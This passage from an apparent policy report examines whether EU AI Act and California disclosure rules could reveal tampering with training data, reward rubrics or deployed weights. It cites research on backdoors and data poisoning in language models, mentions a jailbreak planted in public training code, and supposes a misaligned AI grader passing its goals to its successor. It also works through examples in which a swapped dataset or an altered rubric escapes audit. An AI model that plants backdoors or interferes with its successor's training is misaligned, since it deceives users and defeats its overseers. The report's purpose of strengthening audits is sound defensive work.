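Blankvoort and colleagues built a scoring system to judge such documents. They split the template into individual requirements and wrote 242 metrics, each of which an assessor marks as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. Weighted averages give a transparency score, covering clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, covering accessibility and comprehension. They applied the system to the five documents they could find. Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with about 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as its official public summary, scored 33% and 25%.

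The AI Accountability Lab's current list gives grades from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, and Apertus has an A and an A+. Most of the best grades belong to small or open developers. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* criticizes Anthropic's document for not listing the models that generated synthetic data and not describing the crawled content in enough detail.

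A summary can get a high grade even if an auditor couldn't use it to identify the training data. Bria AI, which makes image models, reported training only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost no information. Blankvoort and colleagues graded how well each company had completed the template, and they gave Bria's summary 100% for transparency in every section on data sources, even though it doesn't show which images the model was trained on.

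### California's separate law on training data

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose anything about training data, but another California law, AB 2013, does. Enacted in September 2024, it applies to generative AI systems and services released since the start of 2022. Since 1 January 2026, a developer has had to publish documentation of the training data on its website before offering such a system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces the statute, which counts testing, validating and fine-tuning as training, so the law also covers companies that only fine-tune someone else's model. It has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models, though it exempts some systems for security, aviation and defence.

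*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics a developer must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their purpose, the kinds of data they contain and the approximate number of data points. The developer must also disclose whether it bought or licensed the data, whether and why it cleaned or processed them, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The remaining topics concern copyright and personal or consumer information.

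On paper, California's law goes further than the EU template in some places. Developers must give "the sources or owners of the datasets", which might mean naming the companies that supplied their licensed and private data. The date of first use would also help an auditor work out the order of events. But the law calls for a "high-level summary", a phrase the legislature chose over a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. It is unclear whether a developer must match each owner to a dataset or can just list some sources.

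Companies have taken the broad reading. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An auditor could not tell from the disclosure which data went into which model.

In the California document, OpenAI puts the start of its data collection at around 2018, but in the EU summary it gives the collection period for its web crawling as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded only in December 2015. The 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else archived, or to when the pages first appeared, but OpenAI doesn't explain it. Although the discrepancy is probably innocent, an auditor would have to resolve it to determine which pages OpenAI collected itself.

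xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law remains in force for now, but it sets no penalties, and the state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition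 Law.

### Public and private data

Under the EU rules, model providers disclose the most detail about data that anyone can find on the web and the least about data that only insiders see. An auditor looking for tampering would often want the most detail about the data that only insiders see.

Outsiders can tamper with public data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that such attackers have little control over the result. They cannot be sure that the developer will collect their text, that it will survive filtering, or that it will affect the model as they intended.

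Most post-training data come from private sources, so changing them generally takes inside access, though outsiders can, for example, try to influence a model through the ratings users give its answers. An insider can study the filters and write data that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously, because they expect attacks to come from the open web. An attack on private data may therefore be harder to start but more likely to succeed.

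Reading the data may not be enough to catch poisoned samples. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to filter them out even though the researchers had given it an exact description of the attack. An auditor who can't detect poisoning this way would have to show instead that the files were the same ones the company had approved, and for private data the public documents contain almost nothing to compare them with.

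The European Commission gives a good reason for requiring little information about licensed data, which is that the rights holders are parties to the licences. A publisher that signed a contract already knows that the developer has its books, whereas a photographer whose pictures a crawler copied may have no way to find out except from the summary. By the same reasoning, there is hardly anyone to inform about conversations that a developer pays people to write for fine-tuning, because there may be no outside rights holder. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets.

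Even for public data, the summary is only a starting point for an investigator. If researchers learned that someone had planted text in a named public dataset, they could download the dataset and search it, though perhaps not the version the developer used. The summary would be less useful for crawled data. If DeepSeek had listed the code-hosting site's domain in a summary for R1, that would have confirmed that DeepSeek used the site, but not that it had copied the repositories in question.

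### A swapped dataset

Suppose a developer buys 20,000 conversations from a supplier to use for fine-tuning. In them, professionals answer questions about contracts, tax and accounting. After delivery, someone with access to the storage system replaces the file with a copy in which 300 answers subtly favour one company's products. The altered answers are about as long as the originals and cover the same subjects. Nobody notices, and the developer trains on the copy.

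Where the dataset appears in the public summary depends on how the developer acquired it. If the developer commissioned the conversations, they would fall under "other sources", and a sentence about vendors and experienced professionals would cover them. If it bought a ready-made collection, it would give a general description of a private dataset. If the supplier licensed the collection as a rights holder, the developer would only tick two boxes. In each case, it would write the same thing about the altered file as about the original. Its account of how it removes illegal content would also stay the same, because nothing in the 300 answers is illegal.

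The documentation form would be no different, because the provenance box, the supplier and the number of conversations are the same. The developer cleaned the file and checked it for unsuitable material as usual. Under AB 2013, the developer would give the same source, purpose, dates and answer on whether it bought the data. SB 53 has no item in which the dataset would appear.

If the developer wrote that professionals created the conversations, that statement is now false for the 300 altered answers. But the developer believes it and would publish it whether or not any answers had been altered, so it is not evidence of whether they were.

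An auditor could detect the swap by comparing a hash that the supplier computed when it sent the file with one that the training system computed when it read the file. The hashes would differ, and the auditor could then compare the two files to find the 300 answers. If the developer had cleaned or reformatted the conversations in between, the auditor would also need a record of each step and a hash of the file before and after it. A careful developer may already keep these records, but none of these laws requires them, so an auditor could not count on finding them.

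The hashes would not help if someone had altered the conversations at the supplier before delivery. The auditor would then need the supplier's own records of who wrote and edited each conversation. Banerjee and Aarne suggest auditable chain-of-custody records for this purpose. The EU and California disclosure rules apply to developers, so a company that only sells training data does not have to publish anything under them.

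## Recording the steps and settings of training

Two companies could start from identical files and end up with very different models if they rewarded answers of different lengths or trained on legal documents at different stages. Besides the data, an auditor therefore needs the version of the training code, the order of the stages, the settings and filters for each stage, and a record of how the developer scored the model's answers. Scoring can involve other AI models, written rules about how the model should behave, and simulated environments where the model practises tasks.

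### What Annex XI requires

Point 2(b) of Annex XI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to document the design of the model and its training process. This includes the training methods and techniques, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, "what the model is designed to optimise for", and how the model's parameters matter. The annex requires a "detailed description" of the model's elements, but only "relevant information" on how the provider developed it.

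"What the model is designed to optimise for" could mean several things. In pre-training, it is usually a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward, which may come from a program, another model or a person. A provider might also answer with a purpose, such as helpfulness. An auditor could check a formula against the training code but would have nothing definite to check "helpfulness" against.

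Annex XI has no item for code versions, random seeds or logs of the training run. For high-risk AI systems, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation of "the versions of relevant software or firmware". That probably refers to the software in the finished system and not to training code, but it shows that the Act sometimes requires this level of detail.

Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. It covers evaluations, system architecture and, where applicable, the measures for adversarial testing and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". The rest of the annex names no part of post-training. The Code of Practice implements Section 2 through Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). This measure lists architecture, integration into AI systems, evaluations and safety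 mitigations. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests would count as a safety mitigation, but fine-tuning that changes its opinions or tone probably would not, and no other item in Measure 10.1 covers it.

The same chapter requires a high-level description of the training method in the Model Report, but it is much stricter about evaluations. For each relevant evaluation, a signatory must give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and may have to supply more on request. It does not have to supply any examples of answers it rewarded during training. The difference makes sense because the AI Office wants to know how dangerous the model is, and evaluations bear on that more directly than training logs do.

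### The form's fields on the training process

The *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words for a general description of the main training stages, 200 for how and why the company made its key design choices, and 300 for how it turned raw data into training data. A company may write more, but if it described twenty training stages in 400 words, it would have an average of 20 words for each.

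The form's sample answer, just under 80 words, describes the two-stage process mentioned earlier, with one pass over a large text dataset and ten over human preferences. The model starts from random weights, and the developer trains it with Adam, a widely used optimisation algorithm. The first stage uses cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the correct word. The second stage is meant to align the model with human values and make it more useful.

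An auditor with access to the company's systems could check parts of this answer. The code should use the Adam optimizer, and the logs should show one pass over the first dataset and ten over the second. Evidence of a third training stage would contradict the answer.

The sample answer omits the learning rate, batch size, seeds and data order, so nobody could repeat the training from it. It also doesn't specify the method used in the second stage. A preference dataset usually contains pairs of answers, marked to show which one a person preferred. A developer can use these pairs to train a separate reward model and then apply reinforcement learning, or can train the main model on them directly. The sample answer fits both methods. It gives a formula as the aim of pre-training but only a purpose as the aim of post-training, the stage in which the developer shapes much of the model's behaviour.

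Researchers often publish far more about their own small experiments. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, gives a learning rate of 2 × 10^-5 for fine-tuning and one 40 times smaller for reinforcement learning. It also gives the batch size, the type of chip, the number of training examples, and the weight (0.001) of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. For tasks in which the model must prove or refute a statement, the reward is a table of scores for each possible outcome, such as a valid proof or an invalid refutation. Each run used one chip, which is tiny by frontier standards. A frontier developer would have more stages to list, but the settings for each would still take little space.

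### Rewards, graders and environments

Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest stage to document. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and each adjustment to the weights changes the model that makes the next attempt. Much of the text that shapes the model doesn't exist until training is under way, so nobody can hash it in advance. The developer can, however, fix the grader and the tasks before training starts.

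*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, distinguishes rule-based rewards from model-based ones. A rule-based reward comes from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The program gives the same score every time, so an auditor with the program and the saved answers could confirm every score. A model-based reward comes from another AI model trained on human preferences or labels. This reward model only approximates what people want, and the model being trained can exploit its flaws. To confirm the scores, an auditor would need the reward model's weights and instructions, and might still get slightly different results.

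The guide recommends rule-based rewards wherever the task allows them, but programs mostly cannot judge how helpful an open-ended answer is. This is a problem for an auditor who suspects a hidden bias in a model's advice, because the relevant scores probably came from a grader that is hard to check.

The tasks can be complicated software. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes the training of a production coding model that works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Once the model finishes, the training system inserts a test program, runs it and deletes it, so that the model never sees the test and cannot learn to game it. The reward depends only on whether the work passes. When the developers checked one collection of tasks before training, they found that 6.9% were invalid, mostly because the task failed in its own starting state, and removed them. If they had left them in,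 the model would have received zeros for broken tasks, and a description of the training would have been the same.

None of this fits well into a summary of training "content". The European Commission counts AI feedback in reinforcement learning as synthetic data, so a provider must name the grading model if it is on the market. But the summary template has no field for the grader's instructions, the reward program or the environments. It was designed largely for people with rights in the data, who have little use for these details. A provider could describe its rewards in the documentation form under "what the model is designed to optimise for", but a phrase such as "human preferences" would match the sample answer's level of detail.

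An AI grader could also tamper with training. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned AI might interfere with the training of its successor to pass on its own goals. They doubted that models could do this at the time of writing, but thought they might be able to in the near future. An AI that grades its successor's answers would already have a way to interfere, so an auditor would need to know exactly which version of the grader the company used.

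Companies also write specifications of how they want a model to behave, and some use them in training. A signatory's Model Report must include one, covering the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise them, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). The code does not state how detailed the principles must be. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that they need every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. Companies' specifications vary widely in detail. An early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude listed support for "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" without explaining it further, whereas OpenAI's specification gives examples and exceptions for each principle.

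A detailed specification may be the best statement an auditor has of what the rewards should encourage. But the provisions on the specification don't require a company to say which version it used in training or how its graders applied it.

### One changed instruction

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a way to turn an AI grader's judgements into a reward. The grader works through a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Then:

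reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Criteria with negative weights penalise bad behaviour.

Suppose a company uses this method to train a model to advise people in disputes with businesses. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the law accurately, 3 for explaining how to complain to the regulator, and 2 for clarity. Someone with access to the training settings secretly replaces the 3-point criterion with "encourages the user to settle with the business".

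| Answer | Reward under the original rubric | Reward under the altered rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear; explains how to complain | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 |
| Accurate and clear; encourages settlement | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 |

Training now pushes the model towards settlement. The questions, the grading model, the code and the other settings are unchanged. Both answers state the law accurately, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the change. The company is unaware of it and publishes or files its usual documents.

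| Document | What it might contain about this training | Does the change make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | The name of the grading model, as a source of synthetic data | No |
| Documentation form | "We used reinforcement learning with AI feedback to make answers accurate and useful" | No |
| Model Report: training method | "Post-training included reinforcement learning" | No |
| Model Report: specification | "The model should tell users about their legal options" | No, because the company still intends this, but the model may no longer do it |
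| SB 53 transparency report | "Intended uses include consumer advice" | No |
| AB 2013 documentation | The sources and purpose of the datasets | No |

A more specific document might become false. If the company wrote in the documentation form that consumer lawyers had drafted the whole rubric, that would no longer be true of the altered instruction. An auditor could also notice the conflict by comparing the altered rubric with the specification. But on Chan's reading, the code requires a specification to cover only behaviour that matters for systemic risk. Advice about consumer disputes probably doesn't, so the specification might not include the sentence that conflicts with the rubric. It would be more likely to cover an instruction about biological weapons.

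A single instruction could matter even if, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues, post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. The paper is about graders that make mistakes when they apply a rubric, and it does not examine which mistakes lead to which behaviour. In the consumer example, the grader applies its rubric correctly but the rubric is wrong, so a more accurate grader would only push the model more reliably towards settlement.

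### What developers publish voluntarily

SB 53 does not require developers to cover training steps in their transparency reports, but it encourages them to match or exceed industry best practices in these disclosures (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A system card that serves as the report might therefore include more about training than the law requires.

A system card may describe post-training only briefly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) says that the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before SB 53 took effect, presents reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback as the main post-training technique. An auditor can learn from this that graders existed and that some were AI models, but not what the rubric contained, because the technique would have the same name with any rubric.

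Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, shows how much more a developer can publish. EPFL is one of the universities behind the project, and its announcement, *Apertus*, lists the training source code, datasets and intermediate checkpoints among the public materials. The models are too small for SB 53 to cover, and their developers are public institutions with less reason than a company to guard trade secrets.

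In July 2026, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) extended this approach to Apertus 1.5. In an optional field, the institute disclosed that the model receives no prediction target for, on average, one token in every 50 during training, an unusual step that makes it less likely to memorise long passages. An auditor could look for that step in the code.

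Even this summary has gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for synthetic data without naming the models that generated it. For text, it linked to the code that prepared the pre-training and post-training data for version 1, and promised the version 1.5 code "soon". It described the filtering for the new datasets as "very similar" to the earlier work. That is probably true, but an auditor could not have checked what had changed until the new code appeared.

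### Descriptions and records

Checking how a particular training run was done requires a record of that run, not just a description of how training generally works. "We used reinforcement learning with AI feedback" is a description, even if the company expands it to 4,000 words. A record of the same stage would identify the run, code version, grading model and rubric hash, and include the model's answers and their scores.

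With such a record, an auditor could catch the altered rubric in the consumer example because the hash in the record would not match the hash of the rubric the company approved. The auditor could also catch it by regrading a sample of saved answers with the approved rubric. Answers that encouraged settlement would score about 0.7 instead of the recorded 1.0.

Some developers already keep records of this kind. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling reinforcement learning within a budget, includes a checklist for its training runs. The checklist covers the exact saved version of the code, a hash of the settings, a log of the actions taken, a receipt from the evaluator, and a flag that shows whether anyone had edited the code since that version was saved. Without the flag, an insider could change the code on the training machine and the version number would still look right. In *Train What You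 Deploy*, the developers keep a frozen list of each run's settings beside its logs, and their system treats missing information as a failure.

A developer's staff could still falsify records that they control. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that addresses this by observing the training, hashing the data and the finished model, and signing the result. To prevent cheating, the platform does not let users run their own code, so it supports only a few approved procedures for simple prediction tasks. The paper presents it as a proof of concept. Reinforcement learning for a coding model would be hard to fit into such a system, because the model has to run new code constantly. The paper suggests that secure hardware could eventually allow a wider range of code.

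The EU rules would let an auditor base findings on such records but do not require companies to create them. The Transparency chapter of Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to protecting their documentation from unintended alterations and keeping it as evidence of compliance. The AI Office can also request additional information that it needs for its tasks. But the commitment to keep documentation covers only the material on the form, so a company could keep its 400-word description of training for ten years and delete the training logs after one.

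Defenders of general descriptions can reply that these descriptions still commit the company to something. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that it post-trained a model only on human preferences, and a whistleblower later produces logs full of scores from an AI grader. The company cannot claim it had disclosed the grader all along, because it had to keep the old versions of its documentation. A false public statement can also be costly, since the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on the public summary.

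The reply holds when the description is specific and the company's management is hiding something. California's rules support it less, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their frameworks. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would include a company's statements if an employee had secretly altered a rubric.

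Companies also choose how specific to be. "We use reinforcement learning with feedback from several sources" would still be true after almost any discovery about the graders, so a cautious lawyer might well prefer it to the form's sample answer. Even if the description is specific, the whistleblower can't prove it false without logs that the company has kept.

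## How small a change the documents could reveal

Companies can describe their training in vague words, but EU rules set a minimum precision for their numbers. An auditor can therefore calculate how large a change must be to alter a reported figure, and compare that with the smallest change known to affect a model.

### Bands, thresholds and rounding

In the public summary, a provider reports how much data of each type it used by ticking one of three size bands. The *Model Documentation Form* calls for figures, with more digits for the AI Office than for national authorities. These are minimums, so a provider may be more precise.

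| Quantity | Public summary | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens; 1 billion to 10 trillion; over 10 trillion | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Images | Under 1 million; 1 million to 1 billion; over 1 billion | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Audio and video (separately) | Under 10,000 hours; 10,000 to 1 million; over 1 million | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
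| Computing used for training | Not required | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Not required | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | Under 1 month; 1 to 3; 3 to 6; over 6 |
| Energy used for training | Not required | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |
| Number of weights | Not required | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges |

The European Commission describes the summary's size bands as "three very broad ranges". For text, the upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times the lower limit, and the top band has no upper limit. A provider that trained on 11 trillion tokens could double that amount and still tick the same box. The sizes are estimates, and providers may leave out datasets that keep changing.

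A provider has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used for training, measured after filtering. Providers may not split a dataset to get below the threshold. But a provider whose public text data came from fifty datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2%.

A provider lists the top 10% of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by how much content they supplied. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. After crawling 2 million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000.

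SB 53 does not require developers to disclose any quantities about training. Since it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a reader can infer that a covered model passed that threshold, but not by how much. AB 2013 requires only an approximate number of data points.

### How little data can change a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Here the trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. The result held for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them made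 up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a frontier model, or to train in a complex behaviour such as a secret loyalty. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result doesn't prove an attacker could use 250 documents to make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

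Later experiments suggest that more complex behaviours take more poisoned data to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that survived post-training and made an AI agent run an attacker's command. They used models of up to 4 billion weights and counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or 100 million tokens, the most effective version succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model. In a test of a weaker version, reducing the poisoned text from 0.1% to 2,500 documents cut the success rate from 20% to 1.4%.

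Fine-tuning experiments had similar results. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In a model with 4 billion weights, attempts to plant a backdoor always failed with fewer than 750 examples but often succeeded from about 1,000. Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow secret loyalty into models of up to 32 billion weights using about 60,000 conversations, including many that showed when the model should not act on it. A backdoor with a simple trigger needed fewer than 1,000 examples. In *ToxScreen* (2026), which tested models of up to 70 billion weights, success varied with the model and the planted behaviour, without a clear pattern.

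The 250-document result is therefore best read as a low estimate of how many documents an attacker would need. Planting a secret loyalty in a frontier model could take hundreds of times as many.

### What fits inside the rounding

A company that trains on about 15 trillion tokens would report 1.5 × 10^13 to the AI Office. The true total could be anything from 1.45 × 10^13 to 1.55 × 10^13, so the reported figure can be off by up to 500 billion tokens, about 1.2 million times the 420,000 poisoned tokens. Adding the poisoned text would change the reported figure only if the total were just below a rounding boundary, which has a chance of about 1 in 2.4 million. A national authority that receives a figure of 2 × 10^13 knows even less, because that figure can be off by up to 5 trillion tokens.

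An attack that needed far more text would still fit within the AI Office's margin. That margin is 5,000 times the 100 million tokens in Hu and colleagues' experiment. It is also about 4,000 times the size of Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 conversations, even if each were 2,000 tokens long.

The threshold for naming public datasets leaves a similar gap. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. That is more text than Souly and colleagues used to train their 13-billion-weight model. The provider's general description of its smaller datasets could cover many of them.

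The domain list would probably not help much either. An attacker could spread 250 documents over many small websites, most of which would fall outside the top 10%. If the attacker used a large site instead, the site would appear on the list whether or not it contained planted text.

Computing power might seem a better measure, because undeclared training always uses some. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens would therefore take about:

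6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

If the company reports 2.4 × 10^25 operations to the AI Office, the figure can be off by as much as 5 × 10^23, about 8,000 times the number of operations used in the fine-tuning. Further training of that model on about 800 billion tokens could also fit within that margin. Chip-days are even less precise. A report of 4 × 10^5 chip-days, to one significant figure, can be off by as much as 50,000.

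An auditor could still use the totals to look for large omissions. If a company reports 270 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, and the model saw each token once, the rule of thumb gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A reported total of 5 × 10^25 would suggest that these figures leave out about half the training. But rounding in the weight and token counts alone allows any result from about 2.3 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^25, so the check would miss a stage that used a few per cent of the computing. The check also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their weights for each token.

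The EU's thresholds are mostly proportions, and a figure with two significant digits allows a larger absolute error when the total is larger. If an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, as Souly and colleagues found, the disclosures are less sensitive to tampering in larger models. The rounding margin would be about 12,000 times the poisoned text for their 13-billion-weight model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, and about 1.2 million times for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

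### Why more digits would not solve the problem

The European Commission could demand more precise figures, but a company would have to report its total to about nine significant figures to show an addition of 420,000 tokens to 15 trillion. To require providers to name a public dataset of that size, the Commission would have to lower the 3% threshold by a factor of about 700,000. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text might then have to list more than 20 million datasets, which would be too long for a summary.

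A company could report exact totals without revealing that a dataset had been swapped. In the earlier example, the altered file had as many conversations as the original. With a little editing, the person who swapped it could also match the number of tokens exactly, and training on the new file would then take essentially the same amount of computing.

A total can't be used to detect a substitution, however many digits it has, because it is easy to make a different dataset with the same total. For example, "The fee is 10%" and "The fee is 90%" are the same length. A hash can be used to detect this change because it depends on every character and its position, so replacing the 1 with a 9 produces a completely different code. Two files could in theory share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for a secure hash function.

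A hash can also be short. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a code that fits in 64 characters, whether the input is a sentence or an archive of web pages. The Merkle root described earlier is a single hash that covers a whole dataset. With the method in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, a company could prove that one document belongs to a dataset of a billion documents by supplying about 30 other hashes. It would not have to reveal the rest of the data, which should ease concerns about trade secrets.

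A hash can show that a file has changed, but not by how much. A stray space and a completely different file both produce a mismatch, so an auditor would need the files, or hashes of their parts, to tell a harmless change from tampering. Totals are still useful for judging scale.

Hashing is already standard security advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), by cybersecurity agencies from several countries, sets out best practices for protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. According to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, it recommends using hashes when storing and moving data, and keeping a cryptographically signed database of where the data came from.

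### What a hash leaves open

A matching hash does not show that a file was clean when someone first hashed it. Berghoff (2020), who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, proposed using hashes to let an outsider verify a training run in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. He stressed that the method would show which data a developer used but not whether anyone had manipulated them.

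Someone therefore has to inspect the contents as well. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate random samples of 100 conversations from each of their datasets, and it identified poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data. A sample that small would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a large pre-training dataset. If all documents were about the same length, an inspector would have to read about 430,000 documents from the 13-billion-weight model's data to have an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the number would be about 25 million. Banerjee and Aarne warn that sampling and manual inspection become less effective as datasets grow. An auditor could instead scan every document automatically, but would need to know roughly what to look for.

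Nor does a list of hashes show that the list is complete. An auditor could look for undeclared data by repeating parts of the training, but might easily miss them. If training consists of *m* stretches between checkpoints, someone has tampered with *a* of them, and the auditor repeats *v* chosen at random, Berghoff gives the chance of missing the tampering as approximately:

(1 − *a*/*m*)^*v*

If 5 of 2,500 stretches are tampered with and the auditor checks 50, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. To reduce that to 5%, the auditor would have to repeat about 45% of the training. Berghoff thought that tampering with very few stretches might not leave room for enough poisoned data to work. Souly and colleagues' result makes this less reassuring, because if a developer divided 15 trillion tokens into 2,500 stretches, each would contain 6 billion tokens, and 420,000 more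 would hardly be noticeable.

Checks that need less computation have the same weakness. Choi and colleagues concluded that their methods could miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches of training, and so could not yet detect inserted backdoors.

The step-by-step fingerprints in *Training Witnesses* are meant to close this gap by letting a verifier check whether the developer used or left out a particular item. In tests on models of up to 2 billion weights, recording the fingerprints lengthened training by at most 19% in the largest reference run. A developer would have to set up such a system before training began, because nobody can reconstruct the fingerprints of undeclared batches from a finished model.

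## Connecting the records to the model people use

An auditor who accounted for every batch of data and every training step would have verified only the final weights from that training run. If the company released different weights, or someone altered them afterwards, the training records could be accurate but describe a different model from the one people use.

### From the data to the served model

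The auditor needs a chain of evidence that continues past the end of training:

training data → checkpoints → final checkpoint → release file → model running on the company's servers

For each arrow, a record should give the hashes of the input and output, and the operation between them. The first arrows are hard to check because training takes so much computing. The last two take less computing to check but are easy to overlook.

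Developers often convert the final checkpoint before they release it. They may quantise it (store each weight less precisely to save memory) or merge its weights with those of another version. The converted file has a different hash from the checkpoint even if the conversion was harmless. An auditor who had the conversion program and its settings could repeat the conversion and compare the result with the released file, which takes far less computing than repeating part of the training.

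If the company offers the model as an online service, it copies the release file to many machines. It may also run an experimental version for some users or send easy questions to a smaller model. An auditor would therefore want a deployment log that shows which weights each machine loaded and when. The log should also record the system prompt, because editing the prompt can change how the model behaves even if the weights stay the same.

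### A hash or a web address

The "model authenticity" field comes closer than any other in the *Model Documentation Form* to linking the documents to a particular set of weights. In it, the provider enters evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, "where available". The form's examples are a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, and the URL endpoint (web address) if it offers the model as a service.

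Anyone who has the file can compute its hash and compare it with the one on the form. A match shows that the file is identical to the one the provider documented, so nobody has altered it since, for example on a website that hosts copies. It doesn't show how the provider trained the model or whether someone altered the weights before the provider hashed them.

A web address is much weaker evidence of which model is running. Ordinary web security lets a customer be fairly sure that a server belongs to the company, but the address stays the same whichever weights the company loads. An auditor could send the same questions to the service and to a reference copy of the model, but the answers may differ by chance even if the models are identical, and a hidden behaviour might not appear in either set of answers.

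The form's examples make sense for customers, because someone who uses a service never receives a file to check. But if a provider hashed the weights on its own servers and put the hash on the form, AI Office inspectors could later compare it with what the servers were running. A web address is enough for the form, though a provider could add a hash voluntarily.

The field is also only for the AI Office and national authorities. A downstream company that downloads the weights does not receive the hash through the form to check its file against, although the provider may publish the hash elsewhere. Many downloadable models have no form at all, because free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model whose licence forbids commercial use does not qualify for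 this exemption, so its provider would still have to document it.

### Models built on other models

Many models start from another model's weights, so an auditor may have to trace the chain through two or more companies. Under "model dependencies", a provider that modified or fine-tuned a general-purpose model already on the market names that model and, if several versions are on the market, the version. Both downstream companies and the authorities see this field. The public summary has a similar field, in which the provider also links to the earlier model's summary if there is one.

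The field would help an investigator who had found a backdoor in a popular base model identify other models that might have inherited it. But a name is less precise than a hash. A company that built on a tampered copy of a well-known model would enter the same name as one that built on the original.

A provider that built on a model nobody had placed on the market would write "N/A". A provider that started from random weights but trained on another model's answers would also write "N/A", because it would report those answers as synthetic data.

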